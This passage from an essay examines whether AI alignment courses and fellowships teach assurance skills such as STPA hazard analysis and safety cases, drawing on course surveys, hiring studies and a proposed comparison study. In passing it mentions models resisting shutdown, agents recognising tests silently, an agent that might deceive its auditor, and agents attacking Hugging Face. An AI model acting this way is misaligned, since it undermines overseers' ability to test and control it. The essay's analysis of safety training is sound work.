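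The reviewer also found that the course did not clearly specify which hazard machine-learning safety should address, and suggested "a misaligned proxy goal", a goal the model learned in place of the intended one. Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* would call this a cause, not a hazard. The hazard at the hospital is an urgent patient without an appointment. The agent had no misaligned goal and caused that hazard by following its instructions about duplicates, so an analyst who began from the reviewer's hazard would miss it. Even an experienced safety engineer can start looking for the hazard inside the model when the subject is AI.

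Finally, the reviewer noticed that the course explained STAMP but didn't apply it elsewhere. The reviewer doubted STAMP's relevance because there had not yet been a large AI accident to investigate. That doubt is weaker since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and STPA can be used without an accident to investigate. The observation about the course still matters, because students who hear about a method in one lecture and never use it will probably remember little more than its name.

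The Center for AI Safety's textbook for university students still includes ideas from safety engineering, economics and other fields. *Self study*, a list of courses and books, describes the centre's later course, *AI Safety, Ethics and Society*, as using frameworks from existing research fields. The same list includes the *AI Safety Atlas*, a textbook on alignment and governance from the French Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA. Readers can learn from a textbook how a hazard analysis works, but they need someone else to check their own analyses for hazards they missed.

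### A course with a risk analysis project

A graduate course in Japan gives students more to do but does not use the terms of safety engineering. *Beyond Prompting* (Tan, Kamioka and Nguyen, 2026) describes seven weekly sessions of three and a half hours each, for 35 students at a science and engineering university. The sessions cover machine learning, alignment and some governance, with no programming exercises.

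Halfway through the course, each group presents one way an AI system could fail, such as stating something false, and suggests how to test for it and reduce the risk. For the final project, the group must identify the risks of a chosen topic, the people affected and how they could be harmed. It then proposes tests, sets criteria for success and justifies its safeguards. The project and its presentation count for half the mark, and the teachers grade the clarity of the risk analysis and the quality of the argument.

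This assignment comes close to what critics want. Setting the criteria while planning the tests is good preparation for working with a hospital board that has to choose a limit before the results arrive. A group that chose the appointment software would have to think about patients as well as the model. However, the report only has to be longer than two pages, and students don't have to run the tests they plan, so they never have to decide what to do with a disappointing result.

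The table compares the courses whose topics and assignments have both been published. "Mentioned" means a reading or part of a lesson touches on the skill, "explained" means a lesson deals with it, and "practised" means students have to use it. "Not listed" means the published topics and assignments don't include it.

| Course | Length and assignments | Hazard analysis | Safety cases | Risk management framework | Regulatory documents |
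|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Impact, technical | 30 hours; reading, short exercises, a one-page document | Related exercise (kill chain) | Not listed | Mentioned (companies' own) | Not listed |
| BlueDot Impact, governance | 40 hours; reading, briefings, other exercises | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | System cards explained; briefings practised |
| MIT AI Alignment | 8 weekly meetings; no outside work | Threat models explained | Not listed | Not listed | Laws mentioned |
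| ARENA | 5 weeks full time; programming exercises, a project | Threat modelling practised | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Tan and colleagues | 7 sessions of 3.5 hours; two presentations, a report | Simple risk analysis practised | Not listed | Success criteria practised | Not listed |
| ML Safety Course | Videos and review questions | Explained | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |

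None of these courses lists an exercise in writing or criticising a full safety case, though students in Japan practise part of the skill when they have to support their choice of safeguards with evidence. ARENA and the Japanese course provide practice in hazard analysis without naming the methods, so a graduate of either might struggle to convince a safety engineer that the experience was relevant. The ML Safety Course names the methods but offers little practice in using them.

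### What curriculum studies can show

Tan and colleagues also surveyed other courses, in nine entries that include courses at Stanford, Princeton, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon as well as BlueDot Impact's programmes. They found that the university courses on AI safety usually combined machine learning, safety concepts and some work on evaluation. Courses in Japan tended to focus on ethics and general knowledge of AI.

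They rated each entry for technical practice, such as attacking a model, auditing it for bias or repeating the experiments in a published paper. Stanford's introduction to AI safety, Berkeley's student-led course and Carnegie Mellon's course on trustworthy AI all got a "Yes". BlueDot Impact got "Partial", and Princeton's seminar got "Limited".

The rating for Princeton is puzzling because the same survey describes coding projects in which students there repeat or extend technical papers. More importantly for the complaint, a "Yes" doesn't mean that students analysed hazards or wrote a safety case, since the rating covered neither. Tan and colleagues present the survey as illustrative, not exhaustive. It is good evidence that several safety courses include practical work and not only theories about future agents, but it doesn't show whether that work would prepare someone for an assurance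 job.

Zare, Ramesh and Faklaris (2026) do examine preparation for work in *Bridging Technical AI, Societal Impacts, and Workforce Competencies in AI Education*. They began with three courses from one degree programme, then searched outside collections, including a registry of 335 courses, and confirmed 16 courses as suitable. They have so far analysed six in depth, examining the syllabus, aims and assignments of each to see how technical content connected with workplace skills and with harm to society.

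All six courses included workplace skills, but teachers seldom named them as something to assess. For instance, a student might have to give a presentation but not be marked on how well they explained a technical problem to people outside the field. Courses built around cases or projects best connected technology, harm and skills.

None of the six is an alignment course. They include AI literacy, fairness in machine learning and the ethics of language technology, and the researchers left out courses that covered only technical implementation. Three of the six come from that one degree programme. The researchers use "workforce competencies" to mean communication, critical evaluation, interdisciplinary work and similar general abilities, so they would have found the same gap even if every course had taught hazard analysis.

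This study therefore doesn't prove that alignment courses neglect assurance skills, but its distinction between including a skill and assessing it is still useful. For example, BlueDot Impact's students may practise explaining risks in every discussion, but unless somebody judges their explanations against a standard, neither the students nor their future employers know whether the explanations are any good.

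### Far more places for researchers

Training overall also leans towards research. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of publications on hiring in the field up to April 2026, expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to complete technical research fellowships in 2026. It found 15 to 20 governance and policy fellowships and offers a guess that their combined output is in the mid-hundreds of fellows each year. If that means about 500, there are four or five technical research fellows for every governance fellow.

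An earlier count, from August 2025, listed more than 20 full-time fellowships in AI safety, only three of them for people who did not intend to become researchers. That figure of three does not necessarily contradict the figure of 15 to 20. The earlier count left out part-time programmes, and some governance programmes could count as research fellowships because their fellows do policy research. New programmes may also have opened since.

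Neither count measures how many people learn assurance. The review describes governance work as including compliance at AI companies and the development of technical standards, but the skills it lists are mostly those of a policy adviser, such as understanding government, writing memos and building relationships. Doubling the number of governance fellowships might produce more people who can brief a senator but hardly any who can investigate a failure such as a patient's lost appointment.

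The shortage of security training may matter more to some employers. Nearly half of the jobs at AI companies on one specialist job board required information security skills, according to the review, but very few programmes develop them. The AI Security Institute's risk modellers need deep knowledge of either cybersecurity or alignment, but existing fellowships supply many more people with alignment knowledge.

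These figures cover programmes within the community concerned with extreme risks from AI. They exclude university degrees in safety engineering and commercial training for auditors, where someone could learn much of what the fellowships omit. The imbalance is therefore better evidence of how people enter AI safety than of how many people are available to do assurance work.

### How well "agent-centric" describes the courses

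The MIT group's course fits the term best because it covers outer and inner alignment and evidence for misalignment. ARENA fits less well. Its participants spend nearly all their time on models, but they spend much of it learning how models work, which they would need to know even if models had no goals of their own.

BlueDot Impact's technical course is only partly agent-centric, because its readings on coups and pandemics are about people who use AI to do harm. One of the Unit 3 readings on evaluations also covers whether models that resist being shut down are trying to preserve themselves or have received ambiguous instructions. That question is useful to someone who later has to investigate the rule about duplicate bookings. Carnegie Mellon's course covers privacy and the poisoning of training data, neither of which requires a misaligned agent.

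"Agent-centric" describes some courses fairly, but it is a poor name for what the courses have in common. BlueDot Impact's governance course is about power, institutions and international coordination, so the term does not fit it at all. The ML Safety Course also included the wider systems around a model, and the Japanese course requires students to consider who a system could harm.

Most alignment courses leave out the ordinary organisation that buys an AI system and has to work with it. Students learn about the company that trains the model, the government that might regulate it and the criminal who might misuse it. They seldom have to consider a reviewer who has 40 changes to check on a Friday. Replacing every session on deceptive agents with one on export controls would still not teach them to ask an organisation's booking clerks what happens when an appointment disappears.

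## Whether graduates lack these skills

The complaint's third premise, that graduates of alignment courses lack the four skills, is plausible but apparently untested. No published exam, employer survey or set of marked work seems to compare these graduates with others on hazard analysis, safety cases, risk management or regulatory documents. The available evidence is critics' impressions of the field, figures on where graduates work, and employers' accounts of whom they struggle to hire.

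### Whom the critics describe

The strongest version of the complaint comes from a systems safety engineer who has designed safety cases and attended police-led investigations of failure sites, and who campaigns about extreme risks from AI. The engineer argued in 2026 that serious failures usually come from a combination of interactions, incentives and human behaviour, so every part of a system can look acceptable until conditions change slightly. High-hazard industries responded by requiring safety cases, independent challenge and legal accountability for the people who make safety decisions. AI developers rely instead on benchmarks, red teaming and published policies, which the engineer considers useful but no substitute for assurance.

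The engineer knew of no meaningful use of safety engineering in AI safety, and had met serious scepticism about it at AI organisations. The first claim is too strong, since the AI Security Institute has worked on safety cases since 2024 and Mylius has applied STPA to an AI company. But most of the field could still be ignoring these methods.

The engineer also blames safety professionals, saying that many assume their existing frameworks will work on AI unchanged and many refuse to accept that AI is a serious risk. Alignment researchers are right to reject the assumption about frameworks, but some then reject everything else that assurance professionals know.

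All of this is about two professional communities. The engineer doesn't mention courses or their graduates, and suggests other reasons why so few safety engineers work on AI. Safety engineers' methods may not scale to the problem, the engineers may have explained those methods badly, or people in AI may still think that safety means testing what a model can do. If the methods don't scale, teaching them to more people won't help much.

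Part of the engineer's argument counts against the premise that graduates lack these skills. People who write requirements for autonomous vehicles have to ask how the vehicle would fail if it interpreted their instructions in the narrowest or most inconvenient way. Alignment students learn to ask the same question when they study reward hacking.

Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology, who worked on the STPA case studies of the sepsis warning and the image generators, criticises the field's concepts. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) responds to the *International AI Safety Report*, to which 96 experts contributed. That report defines a system as one or more models plus components such as an interface or content filters, leaving out the users, and defines safety mainly as avoiding harmful outputs. Dobbe argues that safety is a property of people, machines and working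 rules together, so nobody can establish it by examining a model.

He also thinks the field confuses safety with reliability, which safety engineers treat as separate properties. A very accurate facial recognition system can help someone persecute a minority. Aviation, on the other hand, can tolerate an AI model's wrong weather predictions because real-time measurements correct them and pilots train for sudden changes.

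Dobbe did not test this criticism on graduates. His evidence is how established experts worded a report, and someone who writes a narrow definition can still know how to interview a clerk. If the criticism does apply to graduates, those asked to analyse the appointment software would draw the system boundary around the agent and its filters, leaving out the release deadline and the booking clerks.

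Dobbe acknowledges that the report calls for system safety approaches and discusses competitive pressure, though its executive summary omits the call. He attributes the field's narrowness to the dominance of computer scientists and software engineers. If he is right, many students would have the same blind spot before their first alignment class.

### Where graduates go

Figures on alumni are better evidence of whether people find work than of what they can do. The best-known figure comes from the mentoring programme MATS, which said in a recruitment notice for summer 2026 that about 80% of its alumni work directly in AI safety or security. It did not explain how it calculated this. In an earlier notice, MATS limited the 80% to people who finished before 2025. It also said that more than 200 alumni were at organisations including Anthropic, RAND and the UK AI Security Institute, but not how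 many were at each.

"Working in AI safety" can also include independent research. MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes in 2024, and fewer than half replied. Of the 72 who did, 78% were doing alignment work, including 29% who were doing research independently. Independent researchers may be very good, but no employer has checked whether they can write a safety case.

MATS also followed up fellows from the extension to one of its 2024 programmes. Within five months, 61% were working full time on AI safety, while 17% still had no job that December. Only 6% were at technical safety organisations. The 61% and the 80% could both be right, because the 80% covers earlier groups, who had longer to find work.

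A later alumni survey had 123 respondents. MATS (2026) cautions that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to answer, so it treats the results as an upper bound on the programme's impact. When alumni explained how MATS had helped them, 32 named better research or technical skills and 30 named a stronger CV. Fellows may therefore get jobs partly because employers respect the programme, which is another reason not to treat a job as proof of skill.

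Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* examined the public profiles of 647 people from nine fellowships, including MATS. Clay estimated that about 80% were working in AI safety, most of them at non-profits. But he made the estimate quickly, judging by eye who counted, without a formal definition of AI safety work. The sample left out people who hadn't mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn.

He gives no count for safety institutes, standards bodies or audit firms. A standards body can be a non-profit, so the large share of fellows at non-profits doesn't show that few go into this work.

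Fellows are also a poor guide to people who have only taken a short course. Most people who took BlueDot Impact's alignment course in 2022 did not go on to work full time on AI safety, let alone in assurance. Of the 342 participants, 123 were later working roughly full time in the field, and 18 of those had been doing so before they started.

Even a complete list of graduates' employers would reveal little about whether graduates lack these skills. In its job notices, the AI Security Institute mostly asks for machine learning or programming, so a graduate could do well there for years without analysing a hazard. The list would also have to record what work graduates do, and ideally whether colleagues have to redo it.

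### What hiring managers call scarce

In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. Interviewees said technical organisations were short of senior researchers who could supervise others. These organisations also wanted people with "research taste", the ability to choose a promising direction and scope a project without constant guidance. In governance, the main gap was policy knowledge combined with direct experience of government. Many technically strong candidates did not know which agencies exist or how officials make policy.

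MATS does not list hazard analysis or safety cases among the gaps. The closest item is its recommendation that researchers learn to judge which threat models are plausible. But MATS held fewer interviews about governance than about research. For these it chose organisations such as think tanks, AI labs, non-profits and government bodies, and it does not mention audit firms or standards bodies.

Other surveys give similar answers. The managers in BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* wanted people who could lead work independently and cared about AI risk. For example, they wanted a policy lead to have worked with government and be able to turn research into clear memos. The article ends by promoting BlueDot's course, which might have affected its emphasis, but a course provider has no obvious reason to hide demand for safety cases.

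The 38 leaders who answered 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025) had the most trouble finding chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who knew about AI. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026) added research managers and executives. Leadership, policy expertise and media engagement ranked highest in a survey of 25 leaders in effective altruism, the movement to which many people in AI safety belong.

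None of these lists includes an assurance skill, but graduates may still lack these skills. The head of an interpretability team who never needs a hazard analysis won't notice that no applicant could do one. The firms that told the UK government they couldn't find staff with the full range of assurance skills are different employers. They weren't complaining about alignment graduates in particular, and may rarely interview any.

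The surveys also overlap. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* warns that much of the published material on hiring comes from a few people and organisations, especially MATS, so articles that agree may be repeating one another. It found "close to zero information" in public about what governance organisations need. Its discussion of governance relies partly on a 2023 post and unpublished data, which pointed to a need for people who combine technical and policy knowledge.

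Several of the leaders surveyed by 80,000 Hours thought a BlueDot course or a fellowship could teach talented people, or those with one to three years of relevant experience, enough about AI for jobs outside technical research. These leaders seem to value the course for the background it provides. For example, a hospital risk manager who took the course before joining such an employer would already have learned risk management in her hospital job.

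Employers may discover a missing skill late. According to MATS, the strongest evidence for a candidate is having worked with them, or a recommendation from a trusted colleague. A mentor can vouch for a fellow's research after three months together, but probably never saw the fellow tell a medical director that a launch had to be delayed.

### Graduates who already do this work

Some people trained in alignment now assess AI risks for a living. MATS's *Alan Cooney*, a profile of a former fellow, describes him as leading a team at the AI Security Institute that assesses the capabilities and risks of new frontier models. He had worked as an investment consultant and founded a company before a Google DeepMind researcher mentored him at MATS in 2022. He is a counterexample to the claim that alignment training leaves people unfit for a safety institute, but his business career may have prepared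 him for the job as much as MATS did.

Geoffrey Irving led alignment teams at OpenAI and DeepMind, as he recounts in *Why I joined AISI*, before moving to the Institute in 2024. He helped start its Safety Case Team soon afterwards. In *Reflections on AISI*, he estimates that about 80% of his technical advising at first was on safety cases. The Institute later split the team because different risks needed different work. Developers had safeguards against biological misuse that the Institute's staff could attack, but experts still disagreed about whether and how people might lose control of an AI system. Irving's career shows that someone with deep alignment knowledge can also work on safety cases. But he had about ten years' experience in AI and machine learning when he joined, so his example is little evidence of what someone who has just finished a six-week course can do.

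Less senior people have tried standards work too. At AI Safety Camp, where volunteers work on projects in teams, one of 14 teams drafted text for standards on high-risk systems under the EU's AI Act. Critics say alignment training omits this kind of task. Someone from a standards committee would have to judge whether the team did it well.

These cases show that some people from alignment can do the work, but not whether most graduates can, because nobody knows how many tried and failed. The Institute's team leaders have public profiles, unlike a graduate whose hazard analysis overlooked the booking clerks. Critics' examples are skewed towards failures, because a safety engineer is more likely to remember a terrible safety case by an AI researcher than an adequate one.

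Earlier careers make the cases even harder to interpret. James Gealy, who leads standards work at SaferAI, co-edits the European standard on AI risk management. Z/Yen's *James Gealy On AI Safety Standards For Frontier Models* (2026) mentions his 15 years in spacecraft testing and operations, which gave him experience of risk management and technical procedure writing. It does not mention an alignment course. If he took one now, he would be a graduate with excellent assurance skills that he had learned before the course.

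More experienced professionals may soon move into AI safety. *New talent is coming to AI safety* includes a group of them, 13 of whom have an average of 15 years in fields such as law, consulting and operations. They described the move as the most complicated career change they had made. A course that attracted many people like them could report impressive graduates without teaching any assurance skills.

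Admissions can also work the other way. For summer 2026, MATS scored applicants to its empirical research track by giving half the weight to research skills, 35% to technical execution and 15% to soft skills. It multiplied the research score by 0.6 if the applicant's experience was distant from the projects they had chosen. Suppose a railway safety engineer scores 80 out of 100 on everything, but MATS classes her experience as distant:

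0.50 × (0.60 × 80) + 0.35 × 80 + 0.15 × 80 = 64

An applicant with the same marks and directly relevant experience would keep the full 80. Only about 600 of some 2,200 applicants reached the final stage, so losing 16 points could easily keep the engineer out. Favouring directly relevant experience is reasonable for a research programme, and MATS has separate tracks for policy and technical governance where she might do better. But if fellows from the empirical track turned out to be poor at hazard analysis, that might be because of whom MATS admitted rather than what it taught them.

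### A study that could settle it

The premise that graduates *therefore* lack the skills is a claim about cause as well as ability. Assessors could measure graduates' ability by marking their work, but to find the cause they would also need to assess similar people who never took the course.

A lottery could provide a comparison group for graduates. ARENA gets far more applications than it has places, so organisers of a course like this could shortlist more qualified applicants than they have room for and choose among them at random. The people who got in and those who didn't would then be alike on average, including in their earlier careers. A further comparison group of safety engineers and auditors in their first two years of work would show what an employer can realistically expect from a junior hire.

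Everyone would get the same file about the hospital and a day to complete five tasks.

| Task | What participants receive | What a good answer includes |
|---|---|---|
| Analyse hazards | A description of the appointment software, and half an hour with an actor playing a booking clerk | The release deadline, and the clerks' reports that never reach the reviewer |
| Write a safety case | Results of 300 clean trials, none run near a deadline | A claim limited to ordinary days, or advice against release |
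| Manage a risk | An estimate of ten harmful changes a year, a limit of one, and a launch on Monday | A memo telling the medical director that the hospital has missed its criterion |
| Record an audit finding | Sixty change records, three of them without prior approval | The requirement, the evidence and the mismatch, with no guess about the cause |
| Question a model test | An agent's outputs, some of which mention being tested | The results with and without those trials, and a warning that the agent may recognise tests silently |

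The actor would mention the help desk only to participants who asked what happens when an appointment disappears. The exam includes a question about model tests because alignment graduates should do well on it. If they also did badly on that question, the cause might be fatigue or a poorly designed exam rather than a gap in assurance skills.

Assessors should not know who wrote each answer, but the wording could reveal the writer's background, because a graduate may write "misspecified goal" where an engineer would write "unsafe control action". The organisers could give everyone a glossary and tell assessors to give full marks for a hazard described in plain words. They would also need to check that assessors agree. If they disagreed as much as the two reviewers in the study by Greenwell and colleagues, a graduate's score would depend heavily on who read the answer.

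The number of participants depends on how large the gap is. Suppose 60% of the junior assurance staff would pass and 30% of the graduates. The standard formula for comparing two pass rates gives the number needed in each group:

7.84 × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.7) ÷ (0.6 − 0.3)² ≈ 39

The 7.84 comes from the conventional 5% chance of reporting a difference that doesn't exist and 80% chance of detecting a real one. About 40 people in each group would therefore be enough. If graduates passed at a rate of 50%, the study would need almost 400 in each group. A course the size of BlueDot Impact's could supply that many, but ARENA could not.

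The organisers would also have to decide whether to allow AI assistance, since a new employee in 2026 would probably use it for a first draft. People interviewed by MATS reported that senior engineers notice when an AI system has designed code badly, while junior ones often accept it. Participants could likewise accept a poor safety case. A language model can turn 300 clean trials into a tidy argument, but the participant still has to ask which days the trials covered. Letting a random half of each group use a model would show whether it closes the skills gap or only makes it harder to see.

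The critics' premise would be right if the junior assurance staff mostly passed the first four tasks and the graduates mostly failed them. The critics would also expect the applicants who lost the lottery to fail, because a course that omits a skill does not improve it. If the graduates did worse than those applicants, the course would have a more serious problem, perhaps because it had taught them to look for every danger inside the model. If the junior staff failed too, it would be unfair to single out alignment courses for not teaching a skill that hardly anyone has at that stage.

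A course could run a much smaller version next month by giving 30 finishing students the hazard analysis and paying two safety engineers to mark the anonymous answers. Without a comparison group, the results would not show what caused any skills gap. But if 25 of the 30 never asked the clerk about missing appointments, the critics would have their first direct evidence that the gap exists.

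## How the skills are learned, and whether alignment courses should teach them

Whether an alignment course should teach students to question the booking clerk depends on how long the skills take to learn, whether a course is a good place to learn them, and what students would have to give up. A trial showing that most graduates never question the clerk would not be enough to decide this. Beginners can learn to apply a hazard analysis method in an afternoon, at least to a system that someone has already described for them. Learning to do the job takes much longer and happens mostly at work.

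### What students can do after three hours

The best evidence on beginners comes from a controlled experiment at the University of Stuttgart. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, taught fault trees, FMEA and STPA to 21 students of engineering and computing. All had some background in the software that controls machines, but rated their experience of safety analysis as low.

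The students worked in three groups of seven. Each group heard a one-hour lecture on safety engineering. For each method, the group then had half an hour of theory, an hour and a half of exercises, and two hours to apply the method to a system. The systems were train doors, anti-lock brakes and the equipment that warns pilots of a collision. Every group used each method once and analysed each system once, so no method was tested only on the easiest system or only by the most able students.

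The task was to find safety requirements for the software. For the train, one requirement might be that the doors stay closed while it is moving.

| Method | Average time | Share of the requirements found | Share of the types of requirement found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault tree analysis | 88 minutes | 23% | 40% |
| FMEA | 94 minutes | 33% | 63% |
| STPA | 116 minutes | 44% | 70% |

The students found the three methods about equally easy to understand and use. STPA produced the most requirements and the widest range, but it took the longest. Its average time was so close to the two-hour limit that some groups may have had to stop early.

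The shares of requirements add up to 100%, which suggests that the researchers compared each method's output with the combined output of all three, not with a list of what an expert would have found. A group could therefore score well by writing a lot and still miss a fatal fault. The comparison also uses only nine group reports, three for each method.

The experiment shows that students can produce an analysis after three hours of teaching, but they had a lot of help, including step-by-step instructions, a worked example, a template and documents that explained how the system worked. The hospital's analyst, by contrast, has no document stating that the clerks' complaints never reach the reviewer.

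Notation may matter too. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner cite an experiment by Jung and colleagues which suggested that fault trees divided by component could help people with little experience. Jung's team ran the experiment first with seven academics and then with 11 industry specialists.

Mylius estimates that someone who already works in system safety could learn STPA within a few weeks. Employers should probably plan on a few weeks rather than three hours, though the estimate is for people who already know how to question an operator.

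### What takes years

*The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) divides a safety engineer's competence into five parts: knowledge of the system, knowledge of the standards, experience of how systems fail in use, understanding of the setting, and judgement about how likely and how serious a harm is. The setting matters because the same failure can be much more dangerous in some places than in others. If a robot's arm moves unexpectedly, the risk may be low in a supervised factory, but it is critical in the home of an elderly person with dementia, who may not understand a warning.

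A course can teach the standards and some of the system knowledge. Judgement develops when people predict what will go wrong and later find out whether they were right. The Stuttgart students handed in their requirements after two hours and never learned whether a train built to meet them would have been safe.

Safety-critical industries therefore rely on supervised practice. Typically, a junior engineer drafts part of an analysis, and an experienced one criticises it and takes responsibility for the result. The junior gets harder work as their drafts improve. Professional registration depends on experience as well as knowledge.

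Siddique based the five parts on theory rather than on tests of engineers. But if they are even roughly right, a graduate would still need a supervisor after ten hours of hazard analysis, and probably after 100. The hospital could reasonably hire her as a junior analyst, but not as its only analyst.

### If a language model writes the first draft

A language model can produce a hazard analysis in minutes, so a student might ask why she should learn to write one. Early tests of language models on this task had mixed results. In *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?* (2023), Diemert and Weber had two analysts who knew STPA grade a model's answers about a simple water heater. According to Siddique, 64% of the answers contained useful information.

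*Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) used ChatGPT to analyse the safety of a car's emergency brake and a system for managing electricity demand. Qi and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT was not reliable enough to work alone but might outperform human experts in a carefully designed collaboration with people. Siddique also cites Charalampidou and colleagues (2024), who found that experts needed to correct about half of the unsafe control actions ChatGPT-4 suggested.

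Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*. They built free software that uses language models to complete parts of an STPA, tested it on real analyses by engineers and researchers, and reported high accuracy. Matching an existing analysis is useful, but it doesn't show that a model would find what the engineers missed. Models have also improved a great deal since these studies, so the error rates are probably out of date.

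A more recent tool, described in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026), shows which parts of the work software can take over. It makes the model consider all four kinds of unsafe control action for every command in the control structure. In each case, the model must describe a danger or explain why there isn't one. The tool also checks for vague constraints, such as "the system should be safe", and for unverified references to standards. It blocks the export of a report for distribution while errors remain, unless the engineer records a reason.

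This would help the hospital, because a tired analyst can easily skip a combination. But the model drafts the list of controllers from a description someone supplies. If that description leaves out the managers who set release deadlines, the tool will check every command except theirs, and the report will still look complete.

The analyst therefore does more checking, and an AI draft can make that harder. Siddique argues that people who start from an AI's list of hazards spend most of their time verifying it, which leaves less time to look for hazards it missed. They may also doubt themselves when they notice one.

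Siddique illustrates this with a calculation in which a system has 100 hazards. An engineer working alone would find 85 of them, and an AI model would find 65. If the engineer reads the AI's list first, Siddique's assumptions imply that she finds only three of the 35 hazards the AI missed, for a total of 68. If she writes her own list first and then asks the AI for gaps, the total is about 90.

These numbers are assumptions. By Siddique's formula, reading the AI's list first would do no harm once the AI could find about 84 of the 100 hazards by itself. (The paper says 74, apparently because of an arithmetic error.) A good enough model could therefore reverse the result, but the engineer would need some way to know that it was that good.

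Early use of a model may also slow learning. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering*, Broccia, Arora and colleagues (2026) asked 34 students to look for faults, such as ambiguous wording or contradictory numbers, in written requirements for two video games. Half used ChatGPT in the first session and the other half in the second, at least a week later. With ChatGPT, the students were about 8% less accurate on average, though the estimate was uncertain, and they saved no significant time. Students who began without it improved by about 12% between sessions, compared with about 7% for those who began with it.

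An experiment with only two possible orders can't cleanly separate slower learning from the immediate effect of using ChatGPT. The students also reviewed requirements rather than hazards, and used models available in May 2025. A current model might well raise their scores, but it could also give them even less reason to think for themselves.

Experts find checking difficult as well. In *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026), two safety experts reviewed defeaters that a language model had written to challenge a safety case, and they agreed little about the defeaters' quality. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) assessed four models as reviewers of assurance cases and concluded that they could not yet replace people.

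Language models therefore reduce the need for someone who can fill in the tables, but someone still has to notice when a table has no row for the managers. Students probably have to draw a few bad control structures of their own before they can do that.

### Who needs the lessons?

The main argument for teaching these skills is that some graduates already go into assurance work and have no obvious way to prepare for it. At the panel that ICAEW reported on, Cari Miller said of AI assurance, "There's no university course for this." She had taught herself from standards, experts' talks and software companies' product demonstrations. A recent graduate is less likely than someone with years of experience to notice what the seller leaves out of a demonstration.

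A course could also show students that work in assurance, standards and governance exists. Research fellowships in AI safety often accept fewer than 5% of applicants, so many people who hoped to become researchers need another way to use what they have learned.

A ten-hour module on assurance skills would replace a third of BlueDot Impact's 30-hour technical course. The organisers might have to drop material on evaluations, even though that material would help more graduates get jobs at the AI Security Institute than hazard analysis would. If ten out of every 100 students go into assurance, teaching the module to all 100 would take 1,000 hours of students' time, including 900 hours from people who may never write a safety case. If the module were optional and only those ten took it, it would take 100 hours.

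Another alternative is to divide the work among specialists. Miller called assurance a "team sport". In her view, assessing a system's performance requires a data scientist, while assessing governance might call for an industrial-organisational psychologist, who studies how people behave at work. Few people could be both, and a course that tried to train people in both subjects would probably teach neither well.

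But a team can fail when one specialist hands work to another. An alignment researcher may report 300 clean trials without mentioning that none took place near a deadline, because nobody told her deadlines matter. The risk manager may not ask, because he assumes she chose a fair sample. To prevent this, each needs to know what the other will do with the result. An hour or two on a case like the hospital's might be enough to teach this, and every student would benefit from it.

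Employers can teach the rest, as UK assurance firms already do through in-house training. Under a scheme called Client Zero, staff at the accountancy firm EY try out AI on the firm's own systems before offering it to clients. EY also awards badges, from bronze to platinum, as people train themselves. Gareth James, a partner at EY, thinks that anyone who assures an AI system should at least have used one and helped to build one. ARENA's graduates would probably meet that standard, unlike many auditors.

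This argument is convincing for a firm of EY's size, but the hospital hiring its first AI risk analyst has nobody to run such a scheme. In-house training also doesn't help graduates who can't get the job without some experience. An alignment course could help them, even without making them competent, by having them produce one piece of work good enough to show an employer.

### Can only the technical person learn the other job?

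In an online discussion of careers in AI safety, an experienced hiring manager compared two hypothetical applicants for a senior management post. One had trained as an AI safety researcher and gone on to manage other researchers. The other had an MBA and had managed people at a technology company. Given only this information, the hiring manager would choose the researcher, reasoning that a technical person can learn to manage adequately, but the other applicant could not learn enough about the technology to set good priorities.

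A former civil servant agreed, and recalled teaching mathematics to non-technical people at another organisation. All of them had dropped out.

The same argument is weaker for assurance, because safety engineers are already technical people. Someone who calculates failure rates for aircraft brakes is much better prepared to learn about AI than a manager who stopped studying mathematics at 16. The argument therefore doesn't justify teaching alignment graduates about hazards instead of teaching safety engineers about AI. It applies better to some lawyers and governance auditors, who may never be able to judge whether a test detects reward hacking, though in a team they can leave that judgement to technical colleagues.

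It is also unclear whether engineers or alignment graduates have more to learn. An engineer may need years to become good at machine-learning research, but to analyse the hospital's coding agent she mainly needs to know how such agents fail. An alignment graduate can learn the steps of STPA much faster than she can gain ten years' experience of investigating accidents.

The civil servant's account of how technical people learn to lead is more helpful. They take on small responsibilities at work, then larger ones, and get feedback on how they did. This closely resembles supervised practice in safety engineering. If alignment graduates learn assurance the same way, a good first employer will matter more to them than an extra module.

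### Is AI safety a branch of safety engineering?

What a course should teach all its students depends partly on what AI safety is. If it is a branch of safety engineering, hazard analysis would be a basic part of the subject, and every course should cover it. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that it is not, and define AI safety as research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, whatever its methods.

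Harding and Kirk-Giannini accept that much AI safety research can count as safety engineering. Studies of how a system ends up with the wrong goal, for instance, amount to a search for hazards. But they reject making engineering methods a condition of belonging to the field. That would exclude philosophical work on whether capable agents would seek power, and proposals to license AI models according to the computing power used to train them. Research leaders might then neglect useful projects merely because they use other methods. Harding and Kirk-Giannini add that traditional safety engineering has no analogue for harms from autonomous AI agents.

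The methods may still be useful against such agents despite the lack of precedent, since Mylius applied STPA to one that might deceive its auditor. But the main argument seems right. A philosopher can contribute to AI safety without ever drawing a control structure, so it is hard to claim that every student must learn how.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini also want the field to judge each approach by how much harm it is likely to prevent. Course organisers who agree can't exclude hazard analysis just because it comes from another discipline. The definition covers ordinary present-day harms as well as future catastrophes, so a cancelled scan is an AI safety problem even if no agent had a bad goal. A course advertised as an introduction to "AI safety" therefore has more reason to include hazard analysis than one advertised as covering only alignment.

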